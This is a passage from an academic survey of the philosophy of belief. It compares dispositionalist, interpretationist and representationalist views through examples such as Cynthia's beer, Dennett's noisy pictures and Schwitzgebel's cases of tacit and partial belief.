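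Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, replies on Ryle's behalf that the example doesn't describe the action fully enough. Going to the kitchen for a beer is a different action from going there for a phone, even if the footsteps are the same, and only going for a beer manifests the belief about the beer. This may seem to repeat the question, since it doesn't explain what makes the trip a trip for a beer. A dispositionalist can answer that Cynthia would sit down again if her roommate called out that the beer was gone, but not if he said he had her phone.

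Such tests can go wrong, however. Perhaps on hearing that the beer was gone she would have remembered the phone and gone to the kitchen anyway. Then she would have gone whether or not she believed there was beer, although the beer is why she went. This is easier to explain if something inside her actually caused her to go. But that could have been the thought that struck her in the middle of the film rather than the belief she had held since the afternoon. Davidson himself took beliefs to be dispositions. He held that an explanation by belief refers indirectly to an event, such as noticing or remembering something, that produces the action. So his argument, even if it is sound, doesn't show that standing beliefs are stored items.

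### What ordinary people think beliefs are

Fodor and Churchland both assumed that ordinary people take beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour. Fodor used the assumption to argue that beliefs exist, and Churchland used it to argue that they don't. Neither gave new evidence for it, and Fodor remarked that "squabbling about intuitions strikes me as vulgar." Curry reviewed the psychological research to see whether it supports the assumption.

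He uses the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between dependence and production. One event depends on another if it wouldn't have happened without the other. One event produces another if it helps to bring it about, as the stone's impact does when the glass breaks. Ryle could accept that actions depend on beliefs. Fodor and Churchland both assume that people think beliefs produce actions, as working parts of a mechanism in the head.

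By about the age of four, most children can say what someone with a false belief will do. This shows they understand that people can be wrong about the world, but Curry found no experiment that tested whether children or adults think of the false belief as part of a mechanism. Other research suggests that people explain deliberate actions differently from accidents. Bertram Malle found that the more deliberate an action seems, the more likely people are to explain it by the person's reasons. Henry Wellman and his colleagues found that preschoolers almost always gave physical explanations when something physical had moved a person, and psychological ones when the person had acted on purpose.

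Tania Lombrozo's 2010 experiments come closest to the question. When an outcome depended on two people who had both acted deliberately, participants rated them as causes to a very similar degree, even if only one had been part of the physical process that produced it. For accidents, being part of that process affected the ratings. Curry takes this to show that people aren't concerned with production when they explain deliberate actions. The results are suggestive, but participants rated people as causes of outcomes, not beliefs as causes of actions.

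Malle and Wellman themselves think that people treat reasons as causes of actions, but Curry points out that they cite Davidson for this, not their own data. He concludes, without claiming to have refuted them, that nobody has found evidence that people think of beliefs as inner causes, and that Ryle's view fits what psychologists have found while assuming less. But a lack of evidence for something is only a weak reason to think it isn't there if nobody has tested for it. Curry also allows that people might call beliefs mechanical causes in conversation, yet not treat them as such when they explain what someone did.

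People talk as if there were things in their heads. In a 1950 review of *The Concept of Mind*, Stuart Hampshire complained that Ryle blamed philosophers for a picture of the mind that is one of the oldest in ordinary language. We say that a thought is at the back of our mind, or that a feeling pushed us into doing something. Toon agrees with Hampshire about the language, but thinks we are speaking metaphorically. Someone who advises us to let sleeping dogs lie would be baffled if we asked what breed they were. Toon thinks we are just as baffled by very literal questions about what goes on in our minds.

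Krzysztof Posłajko took the opposite side in his 2024 book *Unreal Beliefs*. He thinks that beliefs exist but aren't real, roughly because people who share a belief needn't have any natural property in common, and that ordinary people are mistaken because they are committed to realism. He has since defended this reading of ordinary talk in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*. Kalis, in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, denies that the everyday concept contains any such mistake. Komorowska-Mach's *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* explains the appearance of realism differently. She thinks that we usually understand other people as a whole and without words, that we have to divide this understanding into sentences to share it, and that philosophers then mistake these sentences for a list of what is in the head.

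This is plausible as an account of conversation, though she presents it only as an alternative explanation that shifts the burden of proof. The dispute also matters less than both sides tend to assume, because people may be wrong if they think of beliefs as inner causes, and even if they don't, the word might still turn out to name something inner, as "malaria" did.

### One item for each belief?

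A representationalist can argue without relying on the noun "belief", say that people and not brains believe things, and wait for evidence before deciding which features of our sentences correspond to something in the brain. The mistake she will find hardest to avoid, which Komorowska-Mach's explanation points to, is assuming that if we can truly ascribe ten beliefs to Cynthia, there are ten things in her for neuroscientists to find. A rainbow shades continuously from red to violet, and someone who counts seven colours in it hasn't discovered seven bands. Cynthia's view of her roommate might be like that. She would agree that he is careless, that he can't be trusted with groceries and that he means well, but we could have described the same outlook in different sentences, and in more or fewer of them.

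Schwitzgebel has pressed this objection hardest, using cases where the number of beliefs a person has stored seems arbitrary. He also thinks that representationalists can't make sense of people who only partly believe something, because a representation is either there or it isn't. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) argues that they can. They could say that such a person has the representation but uses it only on some occasions.

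A more flexible representationalist might give up the idea of one item for each belief. Suppose neuroscientists found that Cynthia's brain keeps something like a plan of the kitchen, with the beer marked on it. The plan would help explain why she believes that there is beer in the fridge, that it is next to the milk, and that there is none in the cupboard, but identifying it with any one of these beliefs would be arbitrary. The representationalist could say that Cynthia has all three beliefs because she has the plan and uses it. "Her belief that there is beer in the fridge" would then no longer name an item in her head, which is a large part of what the critics wanted. The critics and the representationalist would still disagree about Rudolfo, the alien whose insides nobody has seen, because the representationalist would want to know whether he had anything like the plan before agreeing that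 he believed anything.

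## If a belief is not an inner item, what does a report of belief describe?

"Cynthia believes that there is beer in the fridge" is true, and anyone who hears it can predict a good deal about her. If she contains no item with that content, critics of reification still have to explain how the sentence can be true and why a clause about beer should be so useful for describing a person.

### Numbers and weights

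Robert Matthews argued in *The Measure of Mind* (2007) that reports of belief work in much the same way as reports of weight, with propositions in place of numbers. When we say that a bag of flour weighs one kilogram, we relate the bag to the number one, but the number is not an object inside the flour.

The theory of measurement explains how numbers can describe things that have nothing numerical inside them. We start with a relation that we can observe without numbers. If we put two objects on the pans of a balance, the heavier one goes down. A scale of weight is then a mapping *f* that gives each object a number in such a way that

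$$a \text{ is heavier than } b \iff f(a) > f(b)$$

For weight, the mapping can preserve how objects combine as well as their order. If one object balances *a* and *b* together, it gets the number *f(a) + f(b)*. We can then use addition to find out whether a lift will carry eight people, without having to load it. This works because the numbers are related to each other as the weights are.

Some features of the numbers we use to measure objects don't correspond to anything in the objects. We can weigh the same flour in pounds or kilograms, so no single number belongs to the flour itself. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum gets 9 and diamond gets 10, but diamond is several times as hard, and only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Similarly, the sentence we use to report Cynthia's belief has words in a certain order, but it doesn't follow that anything in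 her has parts in that order.

The comparison with weight shows that we can't infer inner sentences from the grammar of "believes", but it gives no reason to think there aren't any. A number used to describe a thing can turn out to measure something inside it. An element's atomic number was once little more than its place in the periodic table, where oxygen came eighth. Then, in 1913, Henry Moseley's experiments showed that the number gives the positive charge of the nucleus. A defender of the language of thought can likewise say that propositions describe Cynthia well because her brain contains sentences.

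Matthews also has to say which relations among a person's states the propositions preserve. Logical consequence is the obvious candidate. If it were preserved, anyone who believed a proposition would also believe everything it entails. This works only for short inferences. People who believe that there is beer in the fridge also believe that there is something in the fridge, but not everyone who can add believes Fermat's Last Theorem. We could say instead that people tend to believe the obvious consequences of what they believe, but what is obvious to a mathematician isn't obvious to a child, so we would need a different mapping for each person.

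We also have nothing that compares beliefs the way a balance compares weights. A balance can show that one bag is heavier than another before we give either a number, but we usually see that two beliefs are related only because we already know what they are about. Ramsey's method of bets comes closest, since its numbers preserve an order that we can read off Cynthia's choices. But to use it we have to assume which propositions she is betting on, and a measurement theory of belief would have to explain that. Until somebody specifies the relations, the comparison with measurement shows that a report of belief *could* be true of a person with no sentences in her, but it doesn't explain what makes the report true.

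### Modelling a whole person

People's failures of logic are less of a problem if a report of belief only has to be a good simplification. Astronomers sometimes treat a planet's mass as evenly spread, which is true of no planet, and still predict its orbit well. Crane thinks we use propositions similarly. We understand how propositions are related better than we understand people, so we use propositions to model people, as Rutherford used the solar system to model the atom. If someone thinks that Scotland should be independent, we expect her to think that some countries should be independent. If she has missed some other consequence, we adjust the model.

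This helps with an old puzzle about animals. A dog chases a cat and runs towards the tree the cat has climbed. Some philosophers deny that the dog can believe that the cat went up the tree, because it doesn't know that trees are alive or made of wood. Crane replies that the sentence picks out part of the dog's point of view well enough to explain what it does, and needn't match it in every respect. For the same reason, he sees no need to choose between rival theories of propositions. If we treat propositions as sets of possible worlds, we can easily work out what entails what but can't tell one mathematical truth from another. So sets of possible worlds model some states of mind well and others poorly.

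These models simplify the "Worldview", Crane and Farkas's name for the totality of a person's unconscious psychological dispositions. The Worldview has no separate part for each belief, and it isn't even divided into beliefs and desires. In Crane and Farkas's example, Sally is certain that dairy cows suffer, but can't accept that a cow's life matters as much as a person's. She buys milk for her children, and sometimes picks a carton that advertises well-treated cows without checking the claim. She may believe that buying milk is wrong but like cheese too much to stop, or she may not care very much about animals. Her dispositions may not determine which. If she thinks it over one evening and becomes a vegan, Crane and Farkas hold that there may be no fact about whether she discovered a belief she already had or made up her mind. They compare the unconscious to a swamp, where pulling something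 out can break it or disturb whatever lies next to it.

It is less clear whether reports of belief and desire are true on this view. Before asking Maja whether she wanted to leave the country, her friends disagreed about the answer. Ali thought she wanted to stay, although she was dissatisfied with a lot. Sofia thought she wanted to leave, but was too anxious about uprooting her family. According to Crane and Farkas, each had a model that could explain and predict much of what Maja did, and both could be right. But Sofia asserted what Ali denied, so they can't both have spoken the literal truth. Crane and Farkas accept that many useful reports are literally false, because hardly anybody has exactly the dispositions that the reports imply. They find exceptions even in simple cases, such as a hotel guest who has moved from the first floor to the seventh and may still press the button for the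 first, although he knows where his room is.

This is a bigger concession than necessary. J. L. Austin's example is "France is hexagonal", which is good enough for a general but not for a geographer, and nobody who says it is claiming that the coast is straight. The guest believes that his room is on the seventh floor by any ordinary standard, since ordinary standards allow for slips. Crane and Farkas are willing to say this too. So a rough report can be true when the person's dispositions mostly fit it, as Cynthia's do in the beer example. Maja's dispositions didn't fit, and Schwitzgebel's verdict is better for such cases. He would say that she was in between, and that it was a mistake either to say she wanted to leave or to deny it flatly. Ali and Sofia might still have found their descriptions useful, even though the descriptions weren't true.

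### The overdrawn bank account

In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett imagines a man whose bank tells him that he is overdrawn. The man concludes that the bank keeps a quantity of "anti-cash" in a container with his name on it, and he wonders how the staff stop it from touching the ordinary cash. But his bank statement describes what the bank is disposed to do. It will honour his payments up to a limit, charge him for the overdraft and give him notes from its machines. The bank has to keep track of this somehow, but a customer can understand his balance perfectly without knowing how.

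An account's balance is distinct from the bank's record of it, which an opponent could liken to a stored representation. If a clerk mistypes the record, the man still owes the same amount. The comparison between beliefs and bank balances does fail in one respect, as Dennett acknowledges. The law requires a bank to specify exactly how it will treat its customers, whereas Ryle wisely did not try to specify exactly how a vain or witty person will behave.

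Dennett thought we manage without such a list because we can work out what a person will do by treating her as rational. He called this the intentional stance, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Work out what she ought to believe, given what she has been able to see and hear.
2. Work out what she ought to want, given her needs and circumstances.
3. Work out what it would be reasonable to do with those beliefs and desires, and predict that she will do it.

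We can also predict things from the laws of physics, or from what somebody designed them to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. In his example, a woman answers the telephone and asks her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss home to dinner. Any human listener can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this only by an immense calculation, and the human's success looks like magic to them. They also miss that the prediction would still have been right if the husband had taken a different route or bought the wine in a different shop.

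### Noisy pictures

Critics suspected that Dennett considered beliefs only a convenient fiction. He answered in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns" with a set of pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each picture started out as alternating blocks of ten black and ten white columns, which look like five black squares in a line. Dennett then had dots changed at random, from about 1% of them in the cleanest picture, where the squares are obvious, to 50% in the worst, where they have vanished completely.

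To send someone an exact copy of a picture, we could send one binary digit for each dot, which takes 900. Or we could say "alternating blocks of ten" and list the exceptions. If each dot has a probability *q* of having changed from black to white or from white to black, then an efficient list of exceptions takes on average about

$$900 \times \left[-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)\right]$$

digits. That is about 73 digits when *q* is 1%, 422 when it is 10%, 730 when it is 25% and the full 900 when it is 50%. The blocks themselves take few digits to describe, so mentioning them makes the message shorter in every case but the last. Dennett proposed this as a test. A pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than a description that goes through the data piece by piece. It doesn't matter whether anybody has noticed the pattern, so an animal in a world without interpreters could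 have had beliefs, which Curry's account denies.

Cynthia's beliefs and desires are like the black squares. A few of them allow us to predict much of what she does, while a list of all her movements would be enormously longer. The predictions sometimes fail, but a pattern can be real despite exceptions, and the hotel guest who presses the wrong button is like a dot that has changed colour. Tides and traffic jams also pass this test, so it shows that there is a real pattern in what Cynthia does but not that the pattern is belief.

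### When two interpretations fit

Two people might see different patterns in the same picture, one a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Dennett accepted that both patterns could be real. This seems to mean that Ali and Sofia could disagree about what Maja wants when there is no right answer.

Davidson thought such indeterminacy was harmless, and compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Someone who says it is 20°C doesn't disagree with someone who says it is 68°F, because a rule converts one scale into the other. The comparison works for interpretations that differ only in wording, but it fails when one interpretation says "she wants to stay" and another says "she wants to leave", because no rule converts one into the other.

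Two interpretations that fit everything a person has done will usually differ on what she would do next. Suppose a hospital abroad offered Maja a good post and found places in a school for her children. Sofia would expect her to accept, and Ali would expect her to think of another reason for refusing. Even if no offer ever comes, there may well be a fact about which she would do, and if so, one friend's interpretation fits her dispositions better. A more serious problem would arise if two interpretations agreed on every disposition. Dennett compared such interpretations to two complete solutions to the same crossword. A very small crossword with two solutions is easy to make, but a large one is extremely hard, because each word has to fit all the words that cross it. Interpreting a person's life is like solving a very large crossword, so a second complete interpretation would be extremely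 hard to find.

We can always rescue a strange interpretation by adding more strange beliefs, as with Cynthia's umbrella. But each addition makes the description longer, so the pattern test gives a reason to prefer the ordinary one. A representationalist will object that a shorter description may still be false, and that what Cynthia thinks about umbrellas depends on her brain, not on how briefly we can describe it. Dennett replies that once her dispositions are settled, no further fact determines which description is true. That is easy to accept about Maja before her friends asked her, since even she had to think about it. It would be hard to accept if beliefs as plain as Cynthia's often had equally good rival interpretations, but every rival anyone has proposed is much more complicated.

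### Pretending that people carry notebooks

Toon (*Mind as Metaphor*, 2023) thinks that reports of belief mention an inner item, but only in pretence. Toon borrows this idea of pretence from Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children play pirates, for example, they might use a cardboard box as a ship and a pile of stones as gold. If Anna shouts that she has the gold, she is pretending, but she is also truthfully telling the others that she has the stones.

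In Toon's view, we similarly pretend that people have notebooks in their heads, in which they write down what they learn. When we say that Mark believes the number 73 bus goes to Oxford Street, we make a move in this game, which is correct if Mark behaves in certain ways. He gets on the 73 when he wants to go to Oxford Street, recommends it to a friend who is going to Soho and is disappointed when a 254 comes instead. These things have little in common, except that we would expect them all from someone with that entry in his notebook. Toon can therefore explain why they belong together, which Ryle's open-ended list does not. He can also explain why nobody has managed to translate talk of belief into talk of behaviour. Many metaphors have no literal equivalent. It is hard, for example, to say in plain words what someone with a chip on his shoulder does.

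But a notebook guides only a person who reads and trusts it. If Mark thought his was full of lies, he would let the 73 go past. To know which behaviour fits the pretence, we must already know how someone acts when he *believes* what is written in his notebook. The metaphor may therefore describe what we are doing when we talk about Mark, but it can't explain what believing is.

Philosophers have worried more about a different circularity. Pretending seems to require beliefs, since someone who pretends that a cup contains water normally believes that it doesn't. If beliefs are fictions, it is unclear who could pretend. Toon answers that pretence is a public activity with rules. A child who pads through the woods growling is pretending to be a bear, whatever is going on inside him, because his growl represents a bear's growl. Toon admits that he still has to explain such activities without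 mentioning imagination. He also has a simpler reply. He denies only the inner notebook and agrees with Dennett that there are real patterns in what people do, so pretending can be one of these patterns. This removes the circularity, but it also means that the patterns make our reports true and the pretence is only our way of pointing to them.

### Can beliefs exist without being real?

Posłajko's *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) relies on David Lewis's distinction between natural and unnatural properties. Having a certain electric charge is a natural property, and things that share it are alike in a way that matters to science. Being either a teapot or a Tuesday is an unnatural property. Zawidzki explains in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence* that Posłajko's central idea is that a category can exist without being real, because even an arbitrary collection exists.

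In his reply to critics, Posłajko says that the concept of belief has two components. The first is its application criteria, the conditions under which we say that somebody believes something. He agrees with dispositionalists that these are superficial. The second is a set of metaphysical commitments, because once we have decided that Cynthia believes something, we tend to infer that a hidden state inside her is causing what she does. Posłajko thinks this inference is mistaken but the report of her belief is still true. People once took "the sun is rising" to mean that the sun moves round the earth, and they kept using the sentence after they learned that it doesn't. Posłajko wants to revise the concept of belief in a similar way, rather than abolish it.

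He can be right about all this only if ordinary people make the inference, which is in dispute, and if "real" means what he says it does. In a 2025 reply, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel suspects that people ordinarily think about belief in both ways. They sometimes treat beliefs as stored causes, but if they imagine a creature with our dispositions and quite different insides, they are inclined to say that it believes things. We can make the concept precise in either way, and he thinks we should choose the one that serves our purposes. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan would act, think and feel just as she does about them, but his mind has a different underlying structure, so somebody suggests that he only "schmelieves" it. You would immediately want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in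 common, because that is what matters when you are choosing a birthday present. Schwitzgebel thinks that "believe" already is that word, or should be.

Schwitzgebel also has more respect than Posłajko for categories that science doesn't need, such as fish. A salmon is more closely related to us than to a shark, so fish don't form a single branch of the tree of life, but it would be strange to conclude that fish aren't real. He holds that beliefs, too, are "real enough".

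Other critics attacked the definition. Bantegnie, in *Dispositionalism and Realism*, objected that Posłajko's line between real and unreal begs the question against dispositionalism. Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, argued that if beliefs are socially constructed, whatever shows that they exist also shows that they are real by Posłajko's own definition. Posłajko conceded that realism comes in degrees, that he had treated representationalism as the standard example of it, and that dispositionalism would also count as realist if the dispositions that make up a belief cluster together in a lawlike way and have an underlying basis. Whether they do is a question for psychologists, and it is more interesting than whether to call beliefs "real".

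We predict each other well by talking about beliefs, and realists argue that this success is evidence that beliefs exist, just as the success of chemistry is evidence for atoms. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* answers that the success comes from our wordless understanding of other people, which infants begin to acquire before they can talk, and not from the sentences about beliefs that we use to report it. This seems right about much of everyday life, but not all. If a stranger telephones and says that Cynthia believes her train leaves at six, we can predict from that sentence alone roughly when she will be at the station.

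*Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation* (2025) draws a different conclusion from such successes. It denies that inner states with content exist, so it rejects beliefs as representationalists conceive them. But it holds that successful reports show that the mind has a logical and syntactic structure. If so, the sentences we use to report beliefs are more like atomic numbers than weights in kilograms, because part of their structure matches a structure inside the person.

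## What goes wrong when beliefs are counted as separately stored items?

How many beliefs does Cynthia have about the beer in her fridge? If reports of belief only describe her dispositions, the question needn't have an answer, just as there is no correct number of ways to describe the shape of a hill. But if each belief is an item in her brain, there should be a definite number, even if nobody ever finds it out. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel argues that this consequence undermines strong forms of representationalism.

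### Four commitments

Schwitzgebel calls his target "industrial-strength" representationalism, and he has Fodor and Mandelbaum in mind. According to *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, it consists of four theses:

- Presence. In standard cases, a person who believes that P has a representation with the content P somewhere in her mind.
- Discreteness. In standard cases, that representation is either there or not there. It is never half-present, except perhaps briefly or rarely.
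- Kinematics. Rational actions result from beliefs and desires acting on each other because of their specific contents, or because of features of the inner symbols that go with those contents. Rational inferences result from beliefs in the same way.
- Specificity. When someone acts or draws an inference, her mind retrieves particular stored representations and not others with closely related contents.

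When Schwitzgebel published an earlier version of this list, Mandelbaum called it a fair and charitable description of his view and thought Quilty-Dunn would agree. But he wanted to adjust Kinematics and Specificity, because he thinks beliefs can lead to action by themselves and his theory doesn't require that desires exist. So Schwitzgebel is criticizing a view that people hold, though many representationalists hold a weaker one. Elizabeth Camp and Michael Rescorla, for example, have argued that some beliefs are structured like maps, and a map doesn't have a separate part for each thing one can read off it.

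### Which belief got her off the couch?

When Cynthia gets up for a beer, Specificity implies that her brain has just retrieved some particular contents. They might include any of these:

- There is beer in the fridge.
- There is beer on the bottom shelf of the refrigerator door.
- There are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge.
- There is probably beer wherever my roommate usually puts it.

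Such contents can differ in how they specify the brand, price, number and location of the bottles, among other things. Suppose there are nine such respects, and Cynthia would accept ten ways of filling in each (such as "some", "at least three" or "fewer than ten" for the number of bottles). That gives 10⁹, or a billion, contents. She would apparently agree to any of them without working anything out. If Specificity is true, there is a fact about how many of them moved her, and which ones.

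Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification, and he thinks it arises only for people with the wrong theory. Historians can explain the First World War in many ways and in more or less detail, and nobody supposes that exactly one sentence states its cause. Suppose someone says that Cynthia got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge. It would be absurd to scan her brain and reply that this explanation was wrong and that the belief responsible was that there was Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door.

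A representationalist can agree that this would be absurd, and say that the scan had made the explanation more precise rather than refuted it. It also isn't absurd for there to be a precise fact about what was retrieved. A librarian who looks up a book in a card catalogue takes out one card, although the book has countless true descriptions. Different contents can also lead to different behaviour. If Cynthia's brain retrieved that the beer was in the door, she should look there first, but if it retrieved only that there was beer in the fridge, she might start with the shelves.

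But this reply works only if Cynthia has few cards. If she had stored a billion near-duplicates, her behavior could not show which ones she had used. The representationalist therefore has to say that Cynthia has stored only a few of these contents and explain in what sense she believes the rest.

### A hundred bottles, a hundred and one

Cynthia believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles of beer in her fridge. She also seems to believe that there are fewer than 101, fewer than 102, and fewer than a million, since she would say so if asked and would be amazed to learn otherwise. She may have infinitely many beliefs like these.

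Hartry Field (1978) and William Lycan (1986) were among the representationalists who took up this problem. The usual solution distinguishes core beliefs, which are explicitly stored, from tacit beliefs, which a person can swiftly derive from her core beliefs. Suppose Cynthia has stored the belief that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. She also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that whatever is in the door is in the fridge. She can quickly derive that there is cheap beer in the fridge, that there are fewer than 101 bottles of Lucky Lager in the door, and endlessly many other things.

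Fodor added in 1987 that a belief must be explicitly represented whenever it plays a part in a mental process. If a neighbour asks to borrow 101 bottles and Cynthia tells him she hasn't got that many, a sentence to that effect must occur in her brain then, but it needn't have been there earlier.

This is a sensible way to avoid an infinite store, but it gives up much of Presence. If Cynthia had stored even 1% of her billion beliefs about the beer, she would have ten million representations of one minor matter. So nearly all her beliefs must be tacit rather than stored. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum keep closer to the original claim. They say that what is stored is "literally believed", unlike what a person could infer from it. But then Cynthia doesn't literally believe most of what we would say she believes. They accept this kind of result, and admit that any scientifically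 respectable representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription".

Those who hold that tacit beliefs are real beliefs have to say what "swiftly derivable" means, and Schwitzgebel argues that the phrase covers things we don't yet believe. If you know that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, you can quickly work out that 112 isn't, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But unless you spend a lot of time thinking about such things, you probably didn't believe this before you did the sum, and were only disposed to come to believe it.

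The dispositionalist needs to draw this line too, since someone who knows the rule is disposed to give the right answer. But he can consider more than how quickly someone answers. Before doing the sum, you might have watched somebody offer to share 112 sweets equally among three children without noticing anything wrong. Cynthia would be astonished to find 101 bottles in her fridge, without doing any arithmetic first. Schwitzgebel can say that this is why she believes there are fewer, while accepting that there are borderline cases.

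The definition has an even worse consequence if "derivable" means derivable by logic, because anything can be derived from a contradiction. People can have inconsistent beliefs, as Lewis once did about Nassau Street. Suppose someone has stored both that the street runs north and that it doesn't. From the first belief, she can derive that either the street runs north or the moon is made of cheese. From that and the second belief, she can derive that the moon is made of cheese. This takes only two steps, so she would tacitly believe it, and she would tacitly believe every other proposition for the same reason.

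Representationalists can reply that they mean the inferences people tend to make, and nobody tends to make this one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that beliefs are kept in separate stores, or fragments, so a person may never bring two inconsistent beliefs together. These are good answers, but they explain what someone tacitly believes by what she is disposed to infer. A representationalist who gives them is close to a dispositionalist about nearly everything Cynthia believes, but still holds that the dispositions must come from something stored.

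### Can anyone tell what is stored?

Schwitzgebel also objects that no evidence supports the division between core and tacit beliefs. Cynthia might have stored that there is beer in the fridge and derive that there is Lucky Lager there, or it might be the other way round. We don't distinguish these cases when we talk about what she believes, and he doubts that psychologists could realistically find out which is true.

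Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think psychologists could use response times to tell whether a belief is stored, because drawing a conclusion should take longer than retrieving a stored belief. Someone who has stored that there are eight planets, but not that there are fewer than 127, should be quicker to judge that the first is true. They accept that this holds only when other things are equal. It may take you longer to remember the password for a website you rarely visit than to judge whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush, even though you have never considered that question.

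Schwitzgebel worries that other differences will swamp the effect. For instance, people may read "Lucky Lager" more slowly than "beer" because the phrase is less familiar. An experimenter could avoid this problem by testing everyone on the same sentence, after some had learned the fact directly and others had learned only facts that imply it. So the distinction is testable in principle, although a very easy inference might be hard to tell apart from retrieval.

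Some evidence about memory suggests that people often store neither sentence. In a 1972 experiment by John Bransford and his colleagues, participants heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Later they tended to think they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*, meaning the log. Participants who heard that the turtles rested beside the log were much less likely to make the corresponding mistake, because a fish can swim under turtles beside a log without swimming under the log. People seem to have remembered the scene rather than the sentence.

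### One map in place of many sentences

This fits the suggestion that Cynthia's brain stores something like a map of the kitchen instead of a sentence for each belief about the beer. Schwitzgebel thinks this reply creates new difficulties.

A map of the fridge would need many additions to represent what Cynthia believes. It would have to show that she isn't sure how many bottles there are, that the cans might be another brand, and that there is beer unless her roommate drank the last of it this afternoon, which would be out of character. A condition like "unless" is hard to draw, and a judgment like "out of character" is even harder. A rich enough map would also imply things that the person who has it doesn't believe. For example, a map showing a triangular plot of land implies that the plot's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone ignorant of geometry doesn't believe this just because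 she has the map.

A very complex representation is also hard to fit into the usual picture of reasoning, in which the mind retrieves an item and holds it in working memory, because working memory has limited capacity. Cynthia would more plausibly use only some aspects of the map when she got up, and we could again ask exactly which ones.

Schwitzgebel then asks how the map is related to the rest of what she believes. She also believes that there is ketchup in the fridge, that her roommate loves ketchup, that the kitchen table came from Ikea, and that the nearest Ikea is thirty miles west. He sees three possibilities:

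1. She has entirely separate representations for the beer, the ketchup, the table and so on. Then we have to say which of a huge number of them she used.
2. The representations overlap. Then we have the same problem, plus a speculative theory about how they overlap.
3. They are all aspects of one enormous representation of the world. This would be in use whenever she thought about anything, so it would no longer make sense to say that she retrieves one belief rather than another.

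The first possibility is less bad than Schwitzgebel suggests. If one map covers everything Cynthia believes about the fridge, she has far fewer representations, even if there are still many. And someone who accepts the third could say that Cynthia consults only a region of her great map. The region's boundary may be slightly vague, just as there may be no exact line where the light from a lamp stops. That would contradict Specificity as Schwitzgebel states it, but it wouldn't make the map unreal.

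There is independent evidence that brains contain something like maps. Neuroscientists have found cells in rats' brains that fire when the rat is in a particular place, and many of them think these cells help to form a map of its surroundings. It is much less clear that brains store beliefs about a roommate's character in a similar way. But whether they do is an ordinary scientific question, so the map theorist still has a substantive view, even though she has given up the claim that each belief is a stored item.

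### People who partly believe something

Schwitzgebel's third problem, the Problem of Indiscrete Belief, challenges Discreteness. Suppose you had a friend at university called Konstantin. You could recall his name instantly then, but twenty years later it takes some effort. After another twenty you can't recall it at all, though you might still pick it out of a list. There doesn't seem to have been a day on which you stopped believing that his name was Konstantin.

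Self-deception can also leave people between believing something and not believing it. A mother says her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she tells her therapist that she is worried about it.

In another case, from Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), a professor called Juliet sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white or Asian student does, and this affects how she grades and runs discussions. If she is hiring an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. Juliet may know all this about herself and want to change.

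Schwitzgebel thinks none of these people fully believes the proposition or fully fails to believe it. Once we have said how they are disposed to act, think and feel, there is nothing more to find out about what they believe. A representationalist seems to have to say there is a further fact, namely whether the sentence is in the belief box.

It doesn't help to say that Juliet is unsure, because she would defend without hesitation the claim that the races are equally intelligent. Degrees of confidence are a separate challenge for anyone who thinks that a sentence is either in the box or not. Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, argues that a view like Fodor's can meet this challenge by appealing directly to people's dispositions. Even if he is right, that explains people who are fairly sure of something, whereas Juliet is completely sure in some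 situations and acts otherwise in others.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have a better reply. They distinguish storing a representation from having access to it. Access can come in degrees, although storage doesn't. Access may take more or less effort, be possible in more or fewer circumstances, and extend to more or fewer of the mind's systems. So Konstantin's name may have stayed in your memory for forty years while gradually becoming harder to recall. They think Juliet has both egalitarian and racist beliefs, stored in separate fragments. Only the egalitarian ones are available when she plans what to say, while the racist ones influence her quicker, less deliberate reactions.

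Both explanations still assume stored items. Schwitzgebel objects that saying Juliet believes both things only adds confusion. To make sense of it, we have to explain that she acts like an egalitarian in some respects and like a racist in others, which is already the dispositional description. But the hypothesis of two stored beliefs does add a prediction. If Juliet's reactions come from a stored belief, new information or an argument might change them even if her experiences with students stay the same, whereas arguments should have little effect if the reactions come from a mere association. A list of her present dispositions doesn't explain why one prediction should be right and the other wrong.

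In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Andrew Moore and George Botterill divide the cases further. The forgotten name is a failure of access. A man who feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but won't defend religion in a debate, has conflicting beliefs, and his circumstances determine which guides him. In other cases a conscious belief conflicts with a state that only some unconscious part of the mind can use. Ben, for example, gets an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed. He complains to his wife and plans another route, but the next morning he sleepily drives to the bridge. Moore and Botterill suggest that an old belief or a habit was controlling him. They compare such cases to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they can't see an object but can walk round it.

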